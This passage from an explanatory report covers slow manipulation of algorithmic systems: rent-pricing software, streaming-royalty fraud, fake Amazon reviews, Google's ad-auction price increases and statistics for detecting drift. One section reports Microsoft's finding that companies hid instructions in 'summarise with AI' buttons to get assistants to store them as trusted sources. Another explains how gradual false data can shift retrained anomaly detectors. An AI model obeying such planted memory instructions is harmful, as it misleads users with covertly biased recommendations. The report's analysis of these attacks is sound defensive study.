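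No court has ruled on whether the renters were right. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval in October 2026 to settlements worth about $360 million. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) quotes a legal expert who says this is not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

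The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in a separate case, and a judge in North Carolina approved their settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents. North Carolina's own case was still active at that point, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

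Some markets may fall between shared and separate pricing. Harrington (2024) notes that many German petrol stations adopted software from a single supplier, a2i Systems. Researchers do not know which local competitors shared a program, so they cannot tell how much of the rise in margins came from separate learning. In Light and Wang's model, a supplier could raise prices without passing on any data, just by running its clients' price tests on the same schedule. A ban on sharing confidential information would not by itself prevent this.

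## Slow manipulation by sellers, publishers and fraudsters

The company's staff can change a ranking system's objective or weights, but outsiders usually have to manipulate it through its data. These outsiders can play songs that nobody is listening to, pay for praise, or publish pages written for a search engine, and the system counts these signals along with the genuine ones.

A fraud that brings in little each day can still be very profitable if it lasts for years. But the main obstacles for outsiders are that false data costs money and that genuine users keep supplying data that counteracts it.

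### Billions of plays with no listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected royalties on songs that his own software played. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), alleges that he ran automated accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music from about 2017 to 2024. It alleges that from 2018 he also acquired hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs for the accounts to play. Prosecutors alleged that the accounts played the songs billions of times and earned him more than $10 million.

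Streaming services generally set aside part of their revenue for royalties, and rights holders share it in proportion to plays:

payment = royalty pool × (own plays ÷ all plays)

Streaming services use plays as a proxy for listening. Suppose a service divides a monthly pool of $4 million in proportion to plays, and people play songs 999 million times that month. A fraudster who adds 1 million false plays receives $4,000. A musician with 100,000 genuine plays gets $400.00 instead of $400.40, and is unlikely to notice the difference.

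Prosecutors charged Smith over royalties, not recommendations, and the royalty formula does not learn from data. But recommenders train on plays, so false plays can also affect what a service suggests to real listeners.

In October 2017 Smith estimated that he could generate 661,440 plays a day, worth about $1.2 million a year. In February 2024 he claimed more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019. Spread evenly over an assumed 400,000 songs, those plays would come to about 10,000 per song in five years, or five or six a day.

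A check on all of one owner's songs together would reveal something odd about Smith's plays, though a check on individual songs would not. In April 2023, his songs received 81 million plays from YouTube Music's family plans, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

Companies in the industry had suspected Smith for years. In March 2018 a distributor, which delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, warned him that one of his songs showed signs of abuse. That October it told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove his releases. In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed Smith had committed fraud. He denied the accusations each time, and by June 2019 he was reporting income of about $110,000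 a month.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that distributes some of the royalties owed to songwriters, halted Smith's payments in March and April 2023, five years after the first warning. Prosecutors did not explain in the indictment what prompted it to act. As with Facebook's downranking fault, people noticed a problem long before anyone stopped it. Divided responsibility may have contributed to the delay, since a distributor that dropped Smith could not stop him from using another, and he used at least three.

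Prosecutors announced the charges on 4 September 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*. Music Business Worldwide later reported that Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026. On 6 October 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to give up almost $8.1 million, less than the indictment alleged. Your EDM's *US Musician Jailed for 18 Months Over $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors put his total earnings at over $14 million, including more than $8 million in fraudulent royalties.

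Smith's lawyers argued that the harm to each artist was negligible, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that every fraudulent play diluted the value of every legitimate one in the same accounting period. Both statements can be true, because in the example above each musician loses very little, but the losses add up to the fraudster's $4,000.

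### Amazon's fake reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers offered to refund customers who bought a product and gave it five stars. Over nine months, research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were seeking such reviews. The researchers then tracked the products' reviews, prices, positions in search results and sales ranks.

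Many of these products already had a lot of reviews, and their average rating was slightly higher than that of comparable products. Almost none came from well-known brands. In the weeks after the sellers bought reviews, the products received roughly twice as many new reviews per week and rose in Amazon's search results and sales ranks. Their average ratings also rose, but fell back within two to four weeks. The other gains were still substantial after more than four weeks.

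A rating raised by paid reviews can fall back quickly because later genuine reviews outnumber the paid ones. For example, if a hypothetical product has 50 reviews averaging 4.0 stars, ten paid five-star reviews raise the average to 4.17. If the next 30 customers are genuine and give it 3.7 stars on average, the rating returns to about 4.0. By then the seller has made 30 sales, some perhaps because of the higher rating.

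Sellers might also have advertised or cut prices when they bought reviews, which would make the reviews look more effective than they were. To separate the effects, the researchers used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this period missed the usual boost but were otherwise similar to the rest, so they could serve as a control group. The comparison showed that the fake reviews themselves had improved products' sales ranks.

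Amazon deleted about half of the reviews on the products in the study. The deletions seemed well targeted, but they took more than 100 days on average, and by then the boost to the rating was long over. Facebook also deleted the groups periodically, but they soon reappeared.

He and colleagues found that sales fell significantly after sellers stopped buying reviews. A feedback loop between sales and search position could in principle have sustained the earlier increase, but the loop behaved as if its gain were below 1, meaning that each rise in sales led to a smaller one. Sellers who wanted to keep the benefit had to keep buying reviews, mainly by giving away the product.

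After fake-review campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, including among new products, and those reviews focused more on product quality. Some economists have argued that fake reviews might help customers by working much like advertising, since sellers of good products could have the most to gain from early attention. If so, ratings should have held up after the campaigns. Sherry He and colleagues conclude that the evidence mainly points to harm, though they acknowledge that ratings are an imperfect measure of it.

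They also note that Amazon has mixed incentives. Fake reviews damage trust in the site, but the company may earn more in the meantime if the reviews increase sales or allow higher prices.

A campaign of this kind is a fairly sudden change for a single product. Any slow effect would be on the marketplace as a whole, where a steady supply of small campaigns could shift search results towards sellers who pay for positive reviews. The study tracked individual products, so it does not show how far Amazon's overall results had shifted.

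### From search spam to the memories of AI assistants

Search engines have faced the same problem for longer. In search spam, people shape web pages and the links between them to rank higher than the content merits. He and colleagues also cite research on sellers who used fake downloads to become more visible in search rankings.

Companies have begun to try something similar on AI assistants, according to Microsoft (2026). Many assistants store facts and preferences between conversations. Microsoft's security researchers found websites with buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI but also carried a hidden instruction to remember the site's company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored the instruction, it might favour that company weeks later, after the user had forgotten the page.

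The researchers examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One was a security company. Microsoft says freely available tools had made the technique easy to use, and compares it to search spam and adware, software that pushes unwanted advertisements.

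These figures are counts of attempts, not successes. Microsoft says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It does not report how many assistants stored an instruction or how much their recommendations changed. Microsoft sells both an assistant and security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

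A planted preference takes effect in one step, so it is not strictly drift. But it can slightly affect many answers, and it may be harder for outsiders to find than a fake review. Reviews are public and researchers can count them, whereas a planted preference affects one person's assistant. That person sees a plausible recommendation and cannot know what the assistant would otherwise have suggested. Most assistants do let users inspect and delete stored memories, so a user who suspects a problem can look for the cause.

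### How far false data can move a detector

Companies often look for manipulation with anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data looks like and flag whatever is far from it. Normal behaviour changes, so engineers keep retraining the detectors. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed for computer network traffic that an attacker can get detectors retrained on recent data to accept gradual change.

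*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how far such an attack can go against a very simple detector. The detector keeps a running average of the data, called the centre, and flags any point more than a fixed distance, the radius, from it. Suppose a music service applies it to each account's daily plays, with a centre of 40 and a radius of 30. The detector flags accounts with more than 70 plays or fewer than 10.

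After each new data point, the detector updates its centre:

new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre) ÷ n

Here n sets the length of the detector's memory. The detector gives the newest figure a weight of 1/n, the same kind of smoothing the airline used for its protection level.

A point that the detector accepts lies at most one radius from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. An attacker who supplied all the data could therefore move the centre a full radius with n points, and three radii with 3n. If the detector instead gave equal weight to everything it had ever seen, moving the centre by D radii would take at least

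n × (e^D − 1)

points, where n is now the number of points it started with. Three radii would take about 19n. But a detector with such a long memory would also respond more and more slowly to genuine changes.

Usually, an attacker supplies only a share of the data, which Kloft and Laskov call ν (the Greek letter nu). Let D be the distance that the centre has already moved, in radii. On average, the next point changes D by at most

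(ν − (1 − ν) × D) ÷ n

The first term is the attacker's push. The second is the pull of the honest data, which still clusters around the original centre. At the start D is zero and there is no pull. As D grows, so does the pull, until the two balance at

D = ν ÷ (1 − ν)

The expected displacement stays below this limit however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the centre by at most about 0.053 radii (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The music service's centre would rise from 40 plays to less than 41.6, and its upper alarm limit from 70 to less than 71.6. An attacker with 20% of the data could move the centre by up to a quarter of a radius, and would need half the data to move it by a whole radius.

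The attacker therefore gains little by prolonging the campaign. With 5% of the data, the attacker would get halfway to the limit after about 0.73n data points, and gains would keep shrinking after that. The formula describes an average, but random variation around it shrinks as n grows.

Kloft and Laskov also tested attacks on a detector trained on 250 real web requests. When the attacker controlled all the new data, it could always get a malicious request accepted by injecting points equal to at most 35% of the original training set. The detector's protection thus comes largely from honest data that the attacker cannot keep out.

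### Where real platforms break the assumptions

The proof of the 0.053 limit assumes that each new point has the same independent chance ν of coming from the attacker. It also assumes that the radius is fixed, that honest points always come from the same distribution, centred on the starting point, and that the detector accepts all of them, even after its centre has moved. One assumption favours the attacker, who is taken to know exactly how the detector works and what it has learned.

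Kloft and Laskov then drop the assumption that the detector accepts every honest point. In the new version, it learns only from points within its radius, and it returns to a saved, safe state if its rate of false alarms exceeds a limit, α. The expected displacement is then at most

(ν + α × (1 − ν)) ÷ ((1 − ν) × (1 − α))

With 5% of the data and a false-alarm limit of 1%, this is about 0.063 instead of 0.053. The guarantee is almost as strong, but the company must keep a clean earlier state and recognise false alarms, which is difficult if it cannot tell honest accounts from dishonest ones.

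On real platforms, the attacker's share also varies across the data. A fraudster may produce 0.1% of all plays on a music service but 95% of the plays of his own songs. If the service learns what is normal for each song separately, ν is 0.95 and the limit is 19 radii. Ten paid reviews are a tiny share of Amazon's reviews, but on a new product with two genuine reviews they make up 83% of the total, which gives a limit of five radii.

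Nor does honest data always stay where it was, because a manipulated ranking also changes what genuine users click on. A small extension of Kloft and Laskov's calculation shows the effect. If the average of the honest data follows the detector's centre for a fraction h of the way, the balance moves to

D = ν ÷ ((1 − ν) × (1 − h))

When h is 0, this is the original limit, and an attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by 0.053 radii. The same attacker can move it by 0.26 radii when h is 0.8, and by more than a full radius when h is 0.95. When h is 1, meaning the honest data moves as far as the centre does, there is no limit. Sales fell after Amazon sellers stopped buying reviews, which suggests that genuine customers did pull those products back.

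Some retrained detectors also appear hard to mislead. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested neural networks that detect attacks on industrial equipment and learn from new sensor readings. On a widely used set of real industrial data, attempts to make their detector accept any of the ten relevant attacks failed. On other data, some attempts succeeded, but only for a few types and sizes of attack.

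Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that detectors for physical systems may be more robust than those in fields such as malware detection. One plausible reason is that physical laws constrain how the readings relate to each other. A tank cannot fill without water flowing into it, so one false reading is likely to conflict with others. No comparable law determines how many plays a song should get or how many stars a kettle should receive.

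Kloft and Laskov's bound also doesn't limit how much an outsider can earn without moving the detector. Songs with five or six plays a day may look normal from the start. In the $4 million royalty pool example, the fraudster supplies 0.1% of the plays. By the formula, that share could shift a detector trained on all plays by at most about a thousandth of its radius, but the fraudster still collects $4,000 a month.

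## Google's small increases in the price of search advertisements

A platform's owner can shift its results by changing the formula, whereas an outsider has to keep supplying false data. Between 2012 and 2019, Google repeatedly changed the formula for the auction that sells text advertisements on its search pages. It kept some of the resulting price increases small enough for advertisers to mistake them for ordinary variation.

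Google's staff designed the changes, tested them on live advertisers and measured the extra revenue. Nothing in the auction malfunctioned, and the system served Google's aim better than before. Advertisers saw their costs rise without knowing that Google had changed the formula, so for them this was slow manipulation by Google itself.

The evidence comes from an antitrust suit that the federal government and a group of states brought in 2020. Judge Amit Mehta gave his findings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). The plaintiffs give their version in the proposed findings that the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) filed after the trial and in the slides of its *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*. The plaintiffs chose the internal documents that helped their case, and the public copies omit many of the figures.

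### How the auction sets a price

Whenever a search brings up advertisements, Google gives each eligible one a score:

score = bid × predicted click rate − blindness

The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for a click, so the first part is the revenue Google can expect from showing the advertisement once. Blindness is Google's estimate of what a poor advertisement costs it later, because people who see useless advertisements click on fewer of them in future.

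The advertisement with the highest score wins the top place. Its price depends on the runner-up's score, and the winner pays only what it needs to stay level with that score. In simplified form,

price per click = (runner-up's score + winner's blindness) ÷ winner's predicted click rate

Economists call this a second-price auction. Adam Juda, a Google vice president, testified that it spares advertisers from worrying about small changes in their bids.

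Suppose advertiser A bids $5.00, with a predicted click rate of 10% and a blindness cost of 5 cents, so its score is 50 − 5 = 45 cents. Advertiser B bids $4.00, with a predicted click rate of 6% and a blindness cost of 4 cents, so its score is 24 − 4 = 20 cents. A wins and pays (20 + 5) ÷ 0.10 = 250 cents, or $2.50 a click, which is half its bid. The gap between the bids is realistic, since Google discovered in 2016 that the runner-up often bid only 80% of what the winner offered, according to PYMNTS.

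Now suppose Google adds 2 cents to B's score and changes nothing else. A still wins with the same advertisement and the same bid, but it pays (22 + 5) ÷ 0.10 = 270 cents, or $2.70, an increase of 8%. A would have paid the same if B had raised its bid to $4.33, so A cannot tell from its bill whether it faced a stronger competitor or Google changed its formula.

### Squashing, format pricing and random swaps

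Google had several ways to raise prices through the formula, and its staff called them knobs. One was squashing, which raises an advertisement's score more the further its predicted click rate falls below the highest in the auction. If Google treats B's click rate as 6.5% instead of 6%, B's score becomes 26 − 4 = 22 cents and A pays $2.70. Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's advertising business, testified that squashing makes the winner pay more on average.

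Squashing also gives less weight to the click rate, which is one of Google's measures of quality. Staff wrote in 2017 that squashing could have "negative user experience consequences". Four years before Google began squashing, its chief economist, Hal Varian, had cited the damage to quality as a reason not to do it.

In 2012 Google introduced format pricing, which raised the cost per click of advertisements with optional extras such as additional links. Advertisers could avoid the charge by leaving out the extras. In 2019 Google replaced format pricing with the randomised generalised second price (rGSP), which advertisers could not avoid.

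Under rGSP, Google scores the advertisements as before, then inflates the runner-up's score. If the winner is still ahead, it keeps its place but pays a price based on the inflated score. Inflating B's score by half, from 20 to 30 cents, would raise A's price to $3.50. If the inflated score exceeds the winner's, Google chooses between the two advertisements at random, with odds that depend on the gap between their original scores. If there is no runner-up, Google inflates the minimum price instead, and the advertisement might not appear.

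The risk of losing the top place encourages advertisers to bid more. If Google inflated B's score to 50 cents, A would have to bid more than $5.50 to be sure of winning. Juda accepted that a winner might have to bid 3.7 times as much as the runner-up to rule out a swap. The court put the figure at 370% more, which would be 4.7 times as much.

Staff also liked that the mechanism was easy to adjust. In a 2018 presentation, they listed the ability to raise prices "in small increments over time" as one of its advantages, and called this "inflation".

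### Testing how much advertisers would pay

Google ran experiments before it made the larger increases. In Gamma Yellow, it raised prices for 15% of advertisers for six weeks, and about half of the revenue gain persisted after they cut back. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, illustrated this with the example of a 10% price increase that left revenue 5% higher. In that example, the number of clicks sold would have fallen by about 4.5% (1.05 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.955).

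Because six weeks is a short time for companies that set their advertising budgets by the quarter or the year, Google ran further studies. These included Kabocha, which tested whether price increases made through squashing would last, and AION, which ran for three months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, AION's results matched those of Gamma Yellow. In 2019 a Google employee described AION as a key piece of reassuring evidence. AION ruled out a large delayed reaction within three months, but it could not show what advertisers would do when they set their next annual budget, or after several such increases in a row.

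Google also interviewed advertisers in mid-2017 to find out whether higher prices would change where they spent money in the long term. The overwhelming majority could not measure how many extra sales their advertising produced, so they relied on proxies. Even large companies found it extremely difficult to compare search with other kinds of advertising. Google's staff concluded that they should worry less about such comparisons than about advertisers noticing a change within search.

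Even an advertiser who noticed a change would probably not have blamed Google. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google found that advertisers attributed 85% of the shifts they saw to their own actions, competition or the season. An advertiser might see its costs rise and lower its bids or rewrite its advertisement without considering that the auction had changed.

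### Why a 10% increase seemed safe

In 2017 Google's staff met to discuss whether to raise prices, whether doing so was acceptable, and how to introduce the increases. Their notes, which the U.S. Department of Justice showed at the end of the trial, contain the line "10% is believed to be safe". One reason the staff gave was that advertisers' costs already fluctuated. Advertisers who accounted for half of all spending saw changes of more than 10% from week to week. The staff added that they had launched increases of 15% "and heard nothing", and that the increases from Gamma Yellow had averaged 20% on mobile phones.

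A price increase lasts, unlike an ordinary weekly swing. Suppose an advertiser's cost per click varies evenly between $2.25 and $2.75 from week to week. After a 10% increase, it varies between about $2.48 and $3.03. In half of the weeks, the price is still within the old range, and in most of the others it is only slightly above it. But an advertiser that used to spend $100,000 a year now spends $110,000 for the same clicks.

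Google also planned to spread increases over 18 months. At an even pace, a 10% increase would be about 0.12% a week, or 0.3 cents on a $2.50 click. Judge Mehta found that Google raised prices incrementally so that advertisers would see the increases as part of the auction's normal fluctuations. Raising prices gradually can also have a more innocent purpose, since it gives advertisers time to adjust their bids. Google could have had both purposes, and the notes on noise show that its staff had considered whether advertisers would notice.

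Google generally did not tell advertisers about the increases. Dischler testified, "We tend not to tell advertisers about pricing changes." For Momiji, a large increase in format prices, staff planned not to announce the change to advertisers or give Google's own sales teams a list of affected customers. For rGSP, Google edited an online help page to explain that a higher-ranking advertisement might pay more in return for greater certainty of winning, but the page did not mention random swaps. In the 2018 presentation, staff had written that they did not want to have to say "we randomize", because of how it would look.

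Because Google staff had chosen price increases that advertisers were unlikely to notice, the lack of complaints was weak evidence that an increase had done advertisers no harm. Staff nevertheless took it as a sign that larger increases were safe.

### A doubling in eight years

Whinston's index of Google's search advertising prices in the United States more than doubled between 2013 and 2021. A price that exactly doubles in eight years rises by about 9% a year, or about 0.17% a week, which is less than half a cent on a $2.50 click. The weekly swings that Google's staff relied on were about 60 times as large.

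The levers cannot account for the whole increase. Dischler testified that some launches had raised prices by 5% for the typical advertiser, and that increases of 10% were possible for some searches. It would take about 14 increases of 5% to double a price. The plaintiffs did not publish a list of launches that adds up to a doubling.

More bidders also raise prices. If a third advertiser with a score of 22 cents joined A and B's auction, A would pay $2.70 without any change in the formula. Some of the additional competition came from businesses that chose to advertise, and Google created some by loosening the match between the keywords advertisers select and the searches that trigger their advertisements.

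Google once showed an exact-match ad only when the search contained the advertiser's exact phrase. In 2012 it added misspellings and plurals, in 2014 it stopped letting advertisers opt out of them, and in 2018 and 2019 it extended matching to words with similar meanings. Advertisers could still exclude individual words, but they had to think of each unwanted variant themselves. Mark Israel, an economist who testified for Google, agreed that more advertisers in an auction probably lead to higher prices on average.

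Google's revenue targets gave its staff a reason to keep raising ad prices. The company expected its search advertising team to increase revenue by about 20% a year, and the team consistently did so from 2010 to 2018. In the later years, most of the growth came from earning more per search, not from more searches.

On 5 February 2019, with quarterly revenue behind plan, Dischler declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, and asked for the quarter's revenue launches to go out that month. Google ended the emergency by 22 March, after a format price increase called SugarShack helped the team meet its target. Dischler described the effort at the time as "shaking the cushions", and testified that he had been trying to find creative ways to meet the quarter's target. Staff could therefore raise prices to close a known revenue gap within weeks, while advertisers had no date from which to start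 looking for a cause.

### Google's own uncertainty about the total

Deliberate increases were only part of the drift, and Google's staff did not know how far prices had moved in total or what the long-term effects would be. *How should AQ think about Pricing?* (2018), an internal paper for Google's Ads Quality team, discusses this uncertainty. It divides price changes into intentional ones, which staff make with the levers, and incidental ones, which are side effects of other improvements. For instance, a new design that attracts more clicks may also change the price of each click. Both kinds of change happened in small steps throughout the year.

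The paper described two dangers in how these changes "stack up over time for individual advertisers". Advertisers might lower their bids, which Google could observe and manage as the cost of an experiment. Or they might become so dissatisfied that they moved their budgets elsewhere, perhaps permanently. The paper treated this second danger as more serious and harder to foresee, because advertisers might make such decisions quarterly or yearly, on "timeframes we can't track".

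Google already had a model that predicted the combined effect of many small changes to advertisements on users' willingness to click, but it had no equivalent for advertisers' willingness to pay. The authors wrote that they could not really evaluate the long-term implications of small price changes. Their colleague Omkar Muralidharan commented that tracking the effects would require bigger changes than usual. Changes small enough for advertisers to overlook were also too small for Google to measure their effects well.

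Another colleague, Jeremy Kubica, questioned the assumption that each advertiser has a fixed maximum price. He suggested that some advertisers judge a new price against the one they are used to, so the price at which they leave might depend on how gradually Google raised it. If they get used to each increase, Google could reach a higher price through small steps than through one jump. If they remember what they used to pay, resentment may build until they leave. The three-month experiment could not show which reaction was more common.

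A comment recording Muralidharan's views states that Google's reviewers generally wanted launches to increase revenue per search, and that "the drift in prices is also somewhat reinforced by our current approval process". In a hypothetical case, engineers submit 100 improvements, half of which happen to raise the cost per click by 0.5% and half of which lower it by the same amount. If reviewers approve 30 that raise it and 20 that lower it, prices end up about 5% higher, even though nobody proposed a price increase. Muralidharan also noted that prices would change even if Google did nothing, because advertisers come and go.

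Early in 2018 Google began a project called holistic pricing to track and control the combined effect of launches. Its main measure was excess cost per click, which compares what advertisers pay after a launch with what the same number of clicks would have cost before it. Each additional click usually costs an advertiser more than the last. Suppose that before a launch, 100 clicks cost $100 and 110 would have cost $115. If an improvement to the search page then brings the advertiser 110 clicks for $110, the excess cost is −$5. Google could then adjust the auction until the 110 clicks cost $115.

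Whinston testified that the purpose was to ensure that Google, not the advertisers, got the whole benefit of each improvement. Google's staff described one of these adjustments as keeping the existing trade-offs stable, and in the example the advertiser can still buy 100 clicks for $100. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic, but they differ over who should benefit when Google makes its advertisements more attractive.

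The measure had the potential to limit drift in either direction, but it took existing prices as its starting point. In September 2019 Lars Hirsch, a colleague, asked how Google knew what a "fair" price was. Thomas Iljic, who had circulated the paper, replied that, simplifying a lot, Google did not know. The project was meant to stabilise current prices because they seemed to be working for advertisers, not to establish what prices should be. Google paused the project in late 2019, according to a written answer it gave during the case.

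### Google's defence and the court's answer

Google argued that advertisers were getting more for their money. An advertiser can pay more per click without paying more per sale. If a click costs $1.00 and 2% of clicks lead to a sale, each sale costs $50 in advertising. If the price later rises to $1.20 per click and 2.4% of clicks lead to a sale, each sale still costs $50. Juda described his team's higher prices more as "better prices or more fair prices" than as increases.

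To show that quality explained the increases, Google would have needed to separate the effect of quality from the effect of the levers. Israel described excess cost per click as an attempt to measure something like a quality-adjusted price. But he acknowledged that he had reported Google's measurements and had done no separate statistical study of how much of the increase came from quality. Google's staff wrote in 2019 that they had tried and failed to get good estimates of what a click was worth to an advertiser.

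The experiments do show that most clicks were worth at least the higher price to the advertisers who kept buying them, but not that the price was competitive, because a company with no close rival can also raise its prices and keep most of its customers. The plaintiffs used the same experiments to argue that Google was in this position. Juda knew of no one at Google who had analysed prices at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. On 1 January 2019, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, asked Iljic why the discussion of advertisers' reactions ignored the other places where they could buy similar traffic.

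Google also said that squashing protected smaller advertisers. Dischler testified that it helped prevent "runaway winners", whose scores are far above everyone else's, and gave other advertisers a chance to break through some of the time. Strong enough squashing can do this, because it raises B's score enough to put B in first place. But the plaintiffs pointed to internal documents in which staff called such changes in ranking "collateral damage". In the milder case above, B gains nothing from its higher score because it stays in second place, while A pays more.

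Judge Mehta sided with the plaintiffs on prices in August 2024. He ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertisements, and had used its power to charge "supracompetitive prices" for the advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Such prices are higher than competition would allow. Google broke the law by using contracts that made it the default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers. The price increases were evidence of its power, but the ruling does not make gradual price increases illegal in themselves.

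In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered remedies that include disclosure of significant changes to the advertising auction. According to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and used its opening brief to ask the appeals court to overturn both the finding of liability and the six-year remedies. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best for their users.

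The government and the states appealed too, because they thought the remedies were too weak, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported in February. When they filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October 2026, the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

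## Why the usual alarms miss a slow change

Google's staff considered a 10% increase safe partly because advertisers' costs already varied by that much. An unplanned drift can also stay within normal variation for months.

Suppose a shop's daily takings vary independently from day to day around a steady average, with a standard deviation of σ, so about two days in three fall within σ of the average. Then a fault in the pricing program starts lowering takings by a further 0.01σ each day. If σ is $1,000, the shop loses $10 on the first day, $20 on the second and $700 on the seventieth.

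### How long a steady drift stays within the noise

A manager who compares one week with the next is looking for a difference of 7 × 0.01σ, which is 0.07σ or $70. The standard error of that difference, roughly its typical size when nothing has changed, is

σ × √(1/7 + 1/7) ≈ 0.53σ

or about $530. The comparison therefore shows almost nothing but noise. Waiting does not help, because the next two weeks also differ by $70.

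Longer windows do help, because the gap between them grows while the noise in each average shrinks. For two adjacent windows of n days each,

gap ÷ standard error = 0.01n ÷ √(2/n)

Suppose the manager acts only on a gap of at least three standard errors, which chance alone produces in a given direction about once in 740 comparisons. Each window must then be about 56 days long, so the drift must run for nearly four months to fill both.

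The manager can do better with a fixed baseline. If she knows the shop's normal takings and the day the fault began, she can average the daily losses since then. After n days the average loss is about 0.005σ × n, with a standard error of σ ÷ √n, so it reaches three standard errors after about 71 days. A sudden loss of 5σ, or $5,000, would stand out the next day. In practice, noise would make each alarm earlier or later, and the manager seldom knows when a drift began.

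The same calculation works for any speed. With d for the daily drift and z for the number of standard errors the manager requires,

(d × n ÷ 2) ÷ (σ ÷ √n) = z

and so

n = (2z × σ ÷ d)^(2/3)

A drift one-tenth as fast takes about 4.6 times as long to find (10^(2/3)). The shop would need 330 days to find it instead of 71.

A more refined method has the same exponent. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, give later days more weight, because more of the drift has built up by then. For a single series of measurements, their approximate upper limit on the average delay is

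(6b × σ² ÷ d²)^(1/3)

where b is the alarm threshold. With b at 4.5, which corresponds to three standard errors, this comes to about 65 days for the shop, so better weighting saves less than a week.

A slower drift also does more damage before the alarm goes off. If the daily loss grows by $10 each day, the losses add up to about $25,000 in 71 days. If it grows by $1 each day, they add up to about $54,000 in 330 days. The sudden loss of $5,000 a day costs about $5,000 if the shop corrects it after one day. Someone quietly taking money from the shop could therefore take more in total by going slower.

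### Adding up small deviations

The best-known method for finding small changes is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up deviations over time instead of judging each day alone. To watch for falling takings, the shop would calculate each day

new sum = max(0, old sum + shortfall − k)

where the shortfall is how far the day's takings are below normal, in units of σ. The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold, h. The allowance k keeps the sum near zero in ordinary times. Because the sum cannot go below zero, a run of good months does not offset a later decline. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the user most wants to catch.

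CUSUM works well for sudden shifts. With k at 0.5 and h at 4, a version that tracks both rises and falls gives a false alarm every 168 days on average, according to R Documentation's manual page for *xcusum.arl*. It detects a lasting shift of 1σ in about 8 days and one of 0.5σ in about 27. A shift of 5σ typically adds 4.5 to the sum on the first day, enough to trigger the alarm.

A drift of 0.01σ a day takes 50 days to reach an allowance of 0.5, and until then the allowance is larger than the average shortfall. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists average delays from a 2009 study by Zou, Liu and Wang. The table compares them with the fixed-baseline calculation for the shop. All three CUSUM versions check for change in only one direction and give a false alarm about once in 1,730 days.

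| Drift per day | Average since a known start | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 14 days |
| 0.01σ | 71 days | 57 days | 62 days | 69 days |
| 0.001σ | 330 days | 231 days | 275 days | 317 days |

CUSUM works about as well as the first method, or better, without requiring the start date, though the two have different false-alarm rates. It still takes about two months to detect the shop's fault. Between the last two rows, its delay grows by a factor of 4.1 to 4.6, close to what the formula predicts.

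Lowering h would trigger the alarm sooner but also cause more false alarms. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) suggests first deciding what rate of false alarms is tolerable, then setting the threshold to match and checking the resulting delay. If each measurement produces one false alarm every 1,730 days, or nearly five years, a platform tracking 1,000 independent measurements would get about four a week. Engineers who get many false alarms start to ignore the correct ones too, according to Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*, which describes how Meta monitors its computing costs.

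Many other detectors compare two windows of recent data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows are better for sudden changes but may miss gradual ones. According to *The Window Dilemma* (2026), the vast majority of drift detectors leave the window size to the user, who therefore has to guess in advance how fast a drift will be.

### Seasons and runs of bad days

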